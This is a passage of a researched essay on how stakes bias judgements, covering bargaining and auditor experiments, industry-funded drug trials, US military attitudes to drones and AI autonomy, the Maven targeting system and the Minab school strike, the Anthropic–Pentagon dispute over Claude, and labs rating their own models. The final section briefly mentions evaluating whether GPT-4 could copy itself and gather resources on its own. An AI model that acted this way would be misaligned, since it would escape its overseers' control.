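Curtis LeMay had commanded bombers for years before he judged missiles, and nobody can know what he would have thought after a different career. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving people the same evidence and randomly assigning each person a stake in the answer. If the groups then disagree by more than chance would explain, the stake is the likely cause, because their training and prior beliefs should be about the same on average.

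### A motorcycle accident in Texas

In the early 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave students 27 pages of material from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each student played one side and tried to negotiate a settlement with a student playing the other. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned a small bonus if they came close. They also stated what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair.

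*The New Settlement Tools* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) describes a 1993 experiment with 160 students. On average, those playing the plaintiff guessed that the judge would award $38,953, and those playing the defendant guessed $24,426. The judge's actual figure was $30,560. The gap between the two sides' views of a fair settlement was even larger, at $17,709. The students' bonus for guessing the award depended only on accuracy, so they had no obvious reason to give a guess they did not believe.

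Pairs whose estimates differed most were the least likely to settle. This might have been only because stubborn people both estimate greedily and bargain hard. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment that tested this by varying when people learned their role. Half knew it before they read the file. The others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their estimates. Those who knew their role while reading reached fewer settlements, which suggests that knowing it affected how they read the file.

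The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over the original finding, but they still considered the replication a success. In their data, the role reduced settlements only by affecting how much weight people gave to each side's arguments.

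Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave an updated version of the case to 468 law students, who each acted as a lawyer for one side. Among students who received no help in countering bias, the two sides' predictions of the award differed by $8,172, a gap that could be due to chance. Their views of a fair settlement differed by $16,351. In standardized terms, the gap in predictions was little more than half as large as in 1993, while the gap in views of fairness was about the same. The researchers had offered prizes of up to $100 for the best predictions. They had also stopped asking students to judge fairness as a neutral party would, so the results are not strictly comparable with those from 1993.

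A stake may therefore distort checkable forecasts less than opinions about what is acceptable. A lab that rates its model's risk as "low" is partly forecasting and partly judging what is acceptable. But paying for accuracy may not remove the distortion. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which students playing prosecutors or defence lawyers remained just as biased when offered 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling.

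Asking people to consider the weaknesses in their own case has worked better, at least with students. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate the Texas case and told half of them to list those weaknesses first. This reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, listing weaknesses eliminated the gap in predictions but hardly changed the gap in views of fairness. Other researchers tried the method with practising lawyers on real cases and found no benefit.

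Practising lawyers seem to be overconfident. Chao and colleagues report a survey in which 481 American litigators each set a minimum goal for a pending case. The median lawyer estimated a 70% chance of reaching that goal, but only 56% of the lawyers did. The survey had no comparison group of lawyers without clients, so it cannot show that representing a client caused the overconfidence.

### Psychologists who thought they had a client

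In the experiment most relevant to assessments of danger, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). The researchers led some of the experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. The experts scored four offenders on two widely used measures of how likely a person is to reoffend.

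Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than experts who thought they were working for the defence did. The difference was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. This resembles the earlier model, in which a stake distorts a report more when there is little evidence, although that model covered only deliberate misreporting.

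The experts were biased even though their ethical codes required them to be objective whoever hired them. These professional norms may have reduced the bias, but measuring that would require a comparison with people who did not share them. The experiment also cannot show which side was closer to the truth, or whether the experts believed their own ratings or were trying to please a client.

### What people working for a client privately believe

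*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe the judgements that suit their clients. In the first experiment, 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States each read five difficult cases and decided whether a company's accounts followed the rules. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

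The difference is modest, but the stake was also weak, since the clients were imaginary and nobody had to justify a decision. The auditors were probably also on their guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They also estimated the correct accounting figures themselves, and the difference between the two groups' estimates was not statistically significant.

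The other two experiments used paid volunteers, mostly young adults. In the first, 56 volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. After reporting to their clients, they gave the experimenter a private valuation and could earn $3 if it was close to that of a panel of finance and accounting professors. The professors valued the company at $14 million. In private, the sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

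The two sides' private valuations differed by nearly $8 million, while their advice to clients about acceptable prices differed by only about $7 million. If the advisers had been knowingly exaggerating for their clients, the private gap should have been the smaller one. Most of the distortion therefore seems to have been sincere. In the terms of the earlier model, the role had shifted the honest estimate *x*, and the advisers had added little or nothing to it in their reports. However, three dollars is a small reward for candour, and some advisers may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients.

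The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. Advisers on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients, as did those who earned more when the client got a better price. This is hard to explain on the interest view, because the fixed-fee advisers gained nothing from the error. Working for a client seems to have been enough to produce it. But the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. If the result holds, an outside evaluator who owns no shares in a lab may still lean towards it when the lab is the client.

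In the second experiment with volunteers, every adviser received a fixed fee and some never met their clients. The sellers' advisers still gave higher private valuations ($16.5 million) than the buyers' advisers ($11.3 million). Getting to know the client did not significantly increase the bias.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. In the experiment on payment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, had already argued that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, and called this "moral seduction". An assessor's sincere statement that money or loyalty had no influence is therefore weak evidence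 that they had none.

### Who pays for drug studies

Medicine has many years of evidence from real organizations, though without random assignment. Drug companies fund many trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
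|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

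Company-sponsored and independent studies were similar in how they randomized patients, followed them up and reported outcomes. Blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, was better in the sponsored studies. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks of study quality cannot explain.

A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by choosing a convenient question, for example by comparing its drug with a rival drug given at too low a dose. The Bureau of Ordnance's gunnery test had a similar flaw, because it tested a method meant for ships at sea on dry land. Companies may also mainly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case many of the favourable results would be correct.

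That last explanation does not account for Cochrane's finding that conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). A promising drug should produce both favourable results and favourable conclusions, so a mismatch points towards bias in interpretation, although only six papers examined this.

### From one adviser to a large organization

These experiments show that a sincere bias can arise within an hour or so, without orders or lies. It is harder to say how large the bias would be in an organization where many people review each assessment. Review should remove some individual mistakes, but it does much less about a bias that all the reviewers share. If each person's estimate is

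estimate = truth + shared bias + individual error

then averaging the estimates of *n* people reduces the typical individual error by a factor of √*n* if their errors are independent, and leaves the shared bias unchanged. The private valuations of the buyers' advisers, for example, had a standard deviation of $5.1 million. The average of 25 such people would typically vary by only about $1 million, but it would still be around $4 million too low by the professors' standard. Agreement among many colleagues can therefore make a biased figure look reliable.

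Combining estimates from people with opposite stakes works better. The average of the two sides' private valuations was about $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. But this works only if the biases are about equal in size and the two sides don't share another error. The Army and the Navy had reasons to give a low estimate of Soviet missiles in 1960, but their forecasts were still too high.

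Real stakes also last much longer than experimental ones. Over years in a job, people could become more biased or learn to correct their bias, and they may gain more from a reputation for accuracy than from pleasing one client. Better evidence on this comes from field trials that change who pays an assessor, such as one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The timing result from the Texas case also makes the earlier test for separating motivated bias from selection harder to interpret. Students who read the case before learning their role were less affected by it, and someone who studied AI risk before joining a lab may similarly keep much the same opinion afterwards. That stable opinion would show little about how they would read new evidence while working there.

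### Industry ties in AI research

Researchers have begun to ask whether AI research has a similar problem, but so far they have mostly measured other things. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch (2025) found that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 but over 11% in 2020. Among papers published from 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These figures do not show that the papers' conclusions are biased, because companies may simply fund the best researchers and give them more computing power.

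Companies can influence a field without influencing any one paper. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) points out that they may support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce findings the companies welcome. It found that research with industry ties leaned towards certain topics. The field could then neglect harms that companies would prefer not to study, even if every researcher were honest and competent.

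Unequal access to data and computing power makes it harder to compare insiders' judgements with outsiders'. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that research on language models and related systems depends on companies for data and computing power, which makes universities vulnerable to corporate influence. But *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) acknowledges that collaborating with companies gives academics data they could not otherwise get. An insider who disagrees with an outsider about a model may be biased, or may have seen something the outsider has not.

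Readers often do not know who has a stake. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. This shows that the five had a conflict of interest, but not that it changed what they wrote.

Some reviewers give less weight to sources that have a stake in the result. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, calls GitHub's controlled studies of its own product rigorous, but relies on independently funded work where it can. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how much GitHub's stake affected its findings. Any difference between vendor and independent findings may also reflect differences in the tools and tasks they tested.

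An experiment like the one on forensic psychologists could separate these causes. Researchers would give a group of outside experts the same test results and transcripts from an AI model, then tell half that the developer had commissioned the review and half that a regulator had. Because both halves would have the same access and expertise, any consistent difference in their risk ratings would come from who they believed the client was. If the developer's own staff also rated the material, any further difference between them and the outsiders could reflect the staff's stake, their experience or the kind of people the company hires.

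## Drones and AI autonomy in the armed forces

The US Air Force's record on drones offers another test of the interest view, because pilots have always led the service and it has been judging aircraft without pilots on board since the early 1960s. Most of these drones are remotely piloted, meaning a crew on the ground flies them over a radio link. AI raises the same question of self-interest for other military occupations by giving machines more autonomy, the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Nobody has yet run an experiment that gives military officers the same evidence about an autonomous weapon but different stakes in it.

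### Predator and the pilots

The Predator, a slow drone that could watch one place for many hours, flew its first combat deployment from Albania in 1995. Its pilots came from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, and the Air Force sent none, according to two Air Force officers, Robert Kinney and David Rayman, in War Room's *The Drone Elegy*. The next year General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, pushed against his own service's reluctance and won responsibility for such drones from the Navy. When naval officers described the Predator's speed and range to Air Combat Command's fighter, bomber and spy-plane pilots, the pilots gave "scoffing laughs". The Air Force took over the programme in October 1997, and General John Jumper then pushed to arm the drone. It first fired a missile in combat on October 7, 2001, and commanders in the field kept asking for more.

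Kinney and Rayman blame a culture that valued piloted aircraft more than the missions those aircraft flew. But the pilots who laughed may have been right about the Predator of the time, which was slow, unarmed and unable to do a fighter's work. If they made a mistake, it was probably expecting the drone to do that work.

The most prominent critic was Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in 2006. He complained in 2008 that when he ran the CIA in 1992, the Air Force had refused to share the cost of "a vehicle without a pilot". In a 2011 speech at the Air Force Academy, he said that fighter and bomber officers had so dominated the service that it neglected other missions. Gates had a stake too, since he was responsible for two wars in which ground troops wanted more drones.

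### Twenty-six fighter wings and one drone wing

Promotions were one way the Air Force's preferences could outlast any one chief of staff. *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013) cites two senators' figures showing that the share of drone officers promoted to major fell from 96% to 78% in five years. In other career fields it stayed between 91% and 96%. Pilots who wanted to become generals also had to command a wing, a unit of several squadrons. Drone officers had one such command open to them, compared with 26 for fighter pilots, although drone crews had become the Air Force's second-largest group of aviators. The board that chose wing commanders required recent flying hours, and drone hours did not count.

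Drone pilots may have been promoted less often partly because of whom the Air Force had chosen to fly drones. Many either had not volunteered or had failed a medical examination, and some had not been strong performers. But leaders would probably have sent better officers if they had thought drones were important. Promotion rates for drone pilots had risen by 2019.

Spinetta also lists cuts from 2012 and 2013 as signs that the Air Force was turning back to piloted aircraft. It halved its planned purchases of the Reaper, an armed drone, from 48 a year to 24, and moved to put some of its Global Hawks, large reconnaissance drones, into storage. He contrasts this with General White's protection of the missile programme in the 1950s. But according to Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), the Air Force wanted to spend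 the Global Hawk money on a drone better able to cope with enemy jamming, and Congress repeatedly stopped it. The Global Hawk decision may therefore reflect careful thought about which drones to buy rather than a preference for piloted aircraft.

### Who paid for drones before 2000

Outsiders who accused the Air Force of neglecting drones could not see most of its drone work. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) uses declassified documents and interviews to reconstruct a secret programme that began in the early 1960s. Much of the money came from the National Reconnaissance Office, an intelligence agency whose name was secret until 1992. In December 1972, when bad weather hid North Vietnam from other aircraft, the Air Force relied almost entirely on drones to see what its bombs had hit.

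The intelligence budget paid for more than 40% of American investment in drones from about 1960 to 2000, twice as much as the next largest contributor. The Air Force helped develop every major drone in the intelligence programme and operated all of them. Ehrhard argues that counting this work raises the Air Force's contribution to more than 60%. He attributes the drones' poor results mainly to the lack of a cheap and reliable way to establish their exact position, and to competition from satellites, spy planes and long-range missiles, which could do many of the same jobs better.

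Ehrhard's history also suggests a different explanation for the refusal Gates complained about. In 1992 the Air Force and the reconnaissance office were winding down a large stealthy drone whose cost had grown until Congress cut it. Officers who had just seen one expensive drone fail had a reason, unrelated to protecting pilots' jobs, to refuse another.

Ehrhard was an adviser to the Air Force's chief of staff when the study appeared, and an association of the service's supporters had founded the institute that published it. He had done the research earlier, for a doctorate, and it seems sound. But his funding figures do not refute the interest view. A service led by pilots can be willing to fly drones that someone else pays for and still refuse to buy them with money it could spend on fighters. Ehrhard thinks the easy outside money hindered drones in the long run, because it kept the Air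 Force from building up a group of officers, at every level, who wanted drones and would argue for them.

### Beliefs about revolutions and casualties

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) attributes the United States' choice of unmanned weapons to two beliefs about war held by influential people. The first was that new technology causes sudden revolutions in warfare. Its best-known advocate was Andrew Marshall, who ran a Pentagon office that studied long-term military competition. The second, which dates from the Vietnam War, was that Americans will not support a war that kills many of their own troops.

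People who expected a revolution wanted sensors linked to long-range missiles, so that the United States could quickly find and hit a powerful enemy's forces, while people who worried about casualties wanted aircraft that kept crews out of danger. The wars after September 11, 2001 favoured the second group, and the Pentagon invested heavily in precise, remotely piloted aircraft. According to Hutto's review, *The Hand Behind Unmanned* says the Pentagon neglected other systems, including cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, mines and communications that could survive an attack.

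The belief about casualties may have been wrong. At the book's launch, hosted by the Hoover Institution, Schneider said that Americans mind casualties most when they expect to lose a war or do not believe in it. If so, a mistaken belief led a service run by pilots to buy uncrewed aircraft, which is hard to explain by the pilots' interests.

Schneider and Macdonald also emphasize each service's identity, meaning its idea of what it exists to do. Schneider, an Air Force veteran, says the Air Force has adopted unmanned systems more readily than the other services, but in ways that support its central idea of strategic air power. Hutto describes a service so insecure about its independence that it took on drone missions to avoid losing them. He attributes this to a cultural impulse rather than self-interest. The distinction is weak, since an air force that loses missions also loses money and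 standing, and Halperin's concept of organizational essence is much the same as identity. Hutto also finds the book unclear about causes. It credits individual champions with guiding the choice of weapons, yet they seem to have succeeded only when a war happened to suit their ideas.

### Signed predictions for AI autonomy

If self-interest distorts assessments, a service will underrate autonomy that would replace its dominant occupation and overrate autonomy that would add to its budget, reach or speed. The table lists the error to expect from each party.

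| Assessor | Will underrate | Will overrate | Refuting finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat pilots | Aircraft that fly combat missions without them | Drones that a pilot directs from the cockpit | Comparable experts who do not fly give both the same ratings |
| Commanders and their staffs | AI that chooses a course of action | AI that sorts data or finds targets faster | Independent tests support both ratings |
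| Offices and companies that promote military AI | Nothing | AI for most military tasks | Their forecasts prove too low as often as too high |

In 2026 the Pentagon's civilian leaders were enthusiastic about AI, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, wanted it to become an "AI-first" force. Officers below him may therefore have had more to gain by praising AI than by doubting it, whatever they thought it would do to their own jobs.

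### What soldiers and officers say

The most useful survey for the first prediction is one that Macdonald and Schneider conducted between 2014 and early 2015 of about 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground or help to do so. These troops do not fly, so they had no cockpit jobs to protect, but many still distrusted drones in some combat situations and preferred crewed aircraft. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one.

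Drones made up only about 20% of the aircraft that the average respondent had directed. Surprisingly, respondents with more experience of drones were only slightly more favourable to them, and the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). The share preferring drones was twice as high among those who had more contact than average with drone pilots, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

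If people whose lives depend on air support share the pilots' doubts, the pilots' self-interest cannot fully explain them. But the survey did not include pilots, so it cannot show whether pilots would have rated drones even lower. The sample was also not random, since the researchers found some respondents through others. The respondents were judging the drones of a decade ago.

The second prediction concerns commanders. *Evolving towards military innovation* reports interviews with 17 Australian Army officers and one civil servant about using AI in command and control, the work of planning operations and directing troops. Many officers welcomed AI for processing data, which one called "the dull end of planning". They also liked the prospect of machines giving a small army the fighting power of a larger one. They were much less comfortable with AI making decisions. One said, "Commanders are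 not comfortable if the decision-making process is not theirs". Some also feared that the army would use AI to save on personnel.

This is close to what the interest view predicts, but the researchers traced most of the doubts to the army's experience with earlier technology. The army had spent two decades introducing digital radios, maps and command software, and much of it had worked badly. In one large exercise in 2017, the commander insisted on using new software that his staff could not get to work properly, so they used it to brief him and did their real planning by other means. Officers who had lived through this had good reason to distrust the next technical solution they were promised.

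The interviews don't show whether self-interest explains the officers' views. Sorting data is easier to automate than command, so an officer with nothing to lose might also accept AI for sorting data but not for command. It would help to interview enlisted specialists who had struggled with the same software but would never command a battalion. If they were more willing than the officers to let AI make decisions, self-interest would become a more likely explanation.

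### Drones that serve the pilot

Overrating should be easiest to find where a drone extends what a pilot can do. The US Army's pairing of Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones is a good case, and Steckler knew it first-hand as an Army aviation officer. In Iraq in 2006, a task force used drones and helicopters together with great success. One commander said the pairing raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%, though he was describing his own brigade's work. From 2014 the Army put Shadows into helicopter units to scout for the Apaches.

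The Shadow was an ageing drone built for other work. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. Still, the Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It was still publishing papers on the effectiveness of pairing Shadows with Apaches in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

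In 2016 Michael Lundy, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre, rejected a larger investment in drones. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said. So Army aviation resisted drones that might compete with helicopters for money while overrating one that supported them, as the self-interest explanation predicts. But Steckler also describes an institution that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. Such an institution might have persisted just as long with other faulty equipment, such as a truck, so self-interest may not be why it overrated the drone.

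The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen are jet drones designed to accompany piloted fighters. Since they extend a fighter pilot's reach, the interest view predicts that the Air Force will overrate them. But there are also sound technical reasons for optimism. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A wingman. Large aircraft, unlike small drones, can carry the computers, sensors and power that autonomy requires.

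A high rating for wingmen is therefore poor evidence of bias. A better test would be to ask Air Force pilots to rate the same aircraft, with the same software and test results, in two roles, first directed by a pilot in a nearby fighter and then flying the mission without any fighter. If pilots marked it down for the second role by more than engineers outside the service did, protecting their own role would be a plausible reason. Kinney and Rayman cite a claim by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that cultural resistance in the Air Force slowed work on letting one person control several aircraft. Such control would reduce the number of pilots the service needs.

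### Small drones in 2025 and 2026

Small, cheap drones threaten spending on expensive aircraft and vehicles more directly, because they compete for the same money. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small flying bombs that cost about $100,000 each, whereas most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

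Replicator had no budget of its own and had to spend the services' money, and a committee of the services managed the choice of aircraft. On the interest view, such a committee would choose a few costly weapons that fitted existing units. But two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that slow contracting and divided responsibilities were important causes of its poor results, and American industry could not build cheap drones in large numbers anyway. Those results alone do not show that anyone misjudged the technology.

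The Army seems to move slowly even when no major role is at stake. In 2013 it began developing a replacement for its old fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and running, and it adopted the final version in June 2025. If that took twelve years, a delay in buying drones needs no special explanation. Steckler's study identifies eight kinds of barrier, only one of which is cultural resistance. The others include technical limits, industrial weakness, politics and the difficulty of fitting new equipment into existing units.

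Two later programmes went better. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, scored rival drones on set tasks. A drone from a Ukrainian company and its British partner won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Scored competitions, like the carrier exercises of the 1920s and 1930s, make unwelcome results harder to dismiss. In the summer of 2025, a tiny American company won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, which was flying in combat less than a year later. LUCAS had the advantage of a war in progress and a design that Iran and Russia had already used in large numbers.

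Even with their country fighting for its survival, some senior Ukrainian leaders initially resisted cheap, small drones that a pilot steers through a video feed, because they seemed low-tech. This looks more like a mistaken belief about what makes a good weapon than an attempt to protect a role. The leaders changed their minds quickly when troops at the front demanded the drones, which shows that a strong incentive to be right can help correct such a mistake.

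### Caution and battlefield conditions

Officers may also doubt AI because they know what happens to equipment in war. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, argues that the Pentagon has more often been too enthusiastic about new technology than too cautious. In the 1950s the US Army reorganized into small, dispersed "Pentomic" units to fight on a nuclear battlefield, but found them too weak for ordinary fighting and abandoned them. In the early 2000s it began to redesign its forces around automated and unmanned vehicles, called Future Combat Systems, and cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars. Plummer, a former Army officer, works for a group that campaigns for responsible AI, so he too has a stake in caution.

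Technical evidence supports some of this caution. In one test, US Marines got past an AI sensor by hiding in cardboard boxes. Steckler reports that the best object-detection software performs about 30% worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the laboratory. Weather, smoke, decoys and jamming degrade performance further. General-purpose AI models have improved greatly since Plummer wrote in December 2025, but a better model in a data centre does not help a small drone that has lost its radio link and cannot carry the hardware to run it.

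Ukraine is probably the best available check, because its forces lose ground and lives if they overrate or underrate a weapon. They have adopted partial autonomy eagerly. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and all of its unmanned systems still need at least one pilot. In January 2026 the head of a company that sells AI guidance for drones called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, "overstated". His view carries some weight because companies like his usually gain from optimism.

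An officer who doubts fully autonomous drones agrees with the people who have the most experience of drone warfare, but one who doubts that AI is any use on a drone disagrees with them. Critics who call both doubts "resistance to AI" will mistake a sound judgement for a bias. Better trials would help to distinguish the two, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent test office by nearly 74%.

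### Maven and the Minab school strike

The second prediction is that senior officers will overrate AI that speeds up targeting, because it threatens few of them and gives them something they want. The main example is Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps staff find and process targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000.

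These figures measure speed, not accuracy or military value. Suppose ten people each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets. They can spend an hour on each target if there are 100 a day, but only 72 seconds if there are 5,000. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, the number of wrong ones rises from 1 a day to 50. The staffing and error rate are hypothetical, and software might make each check quicker or better, but a count of targets per day would not show whether it did. Steckler compares such figures to the counts of bombs and sorties in Vietnam, which proved a poor measure of success, and notes that the bombing of Iran has struggled to produce favourable results.

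One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Steckler puts the toll at more than 175 children and teachers, while Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports about 120 children killed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation but had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says they follow the law of armed conflict "to a T".

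Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India (2026) reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Everyone involved has something to lose. Commanders could face blame for approving the strike, and intelligence staff for supplying old information. Palantir could lose contracts, and Anthropic could lose the trust of customers and employees. Officials who speak to reporters anonymously may be protecting their own office by blaming another. These interests don't show that anyone's account is wrong, and several of the accounts could be true together. For example, if the software worked as designed on outdated information and a person approved its output too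 quickly, Palantir could truthfully deny a fault even though critics were right about over-reliance.

An investigator could settle much of this without relying on opinion, using records of how old the intelligence on the building was, what Maven displayed, who had raised a warning, and how long the person who approved the strike looked at the target. Until the Pentagon releases such records, the case is weak evidence about bias in anyone's assessment of AI.

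### Anthropic and the Pentagon

At the same time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over how the military could use Claude. The company's contracts barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

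Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally.

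If self-interest worked in the simplest way, a company that sells AI would overrate its product. Amodei instead gave Claude a low assessment for use in autonomous weapons, which put Anthropic's military business at risk. But the company also had reasons to be cautious. A fatal error by a weapon running Claude could expose it to lawsuits, and its reputation for safety helps it attract staff. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations after they signed contracts without Anthropic's restrictions. Because Anthropic had interests on both sides, self-interest does not clearly predict which assessment it would give.

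People with different stakes have reached similar conclusions about autonomy. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says AI is used almost everywhere but can make mistakes, and Plummer thinks it is too brittle for many combat tasks. Their agreement makes Amodei's view more credible, though the evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns small vision systems on drones, not large models like Claude. Amodei gave no test results in his statement.

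The Pentagon's position was mainly about who should decide how the military used Claude. The department could demand the right to every lawful use without believing that Claude was ready for every use, and its own policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its leaders stood to lose control over a tool that their forces were using in a war. Amodei pointed out that they had threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

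After the refusal, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down these measures, calling them "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

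On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate order that excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law. The court found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had called the model "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their remarks, which helped the Pentagon's case for removing Claude, resemble Amodei's reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons.

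On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would concern the government's power over a supplier, not whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Determining that would require testing Claude under jamming, deception and bad data, and letting people with no stake in the contract see the results.

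## How AI labs assess their own models

Anthropic was assessing its own product when it told the Pentagon that AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Frontier labs also rate their models more formally before releasing them, and critics accuse them of rating the models both too high and too low.

### Too little alarm or too much

Some critics think labs understate risk because a high rating would delay a release. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares a lab's chief executive to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who asks his passengers, a lab decides for itself how much danger is acceptable and tests its own models against that limit. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it judged that the model was "probably not yet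 capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but acknowledged that the question needed more research.

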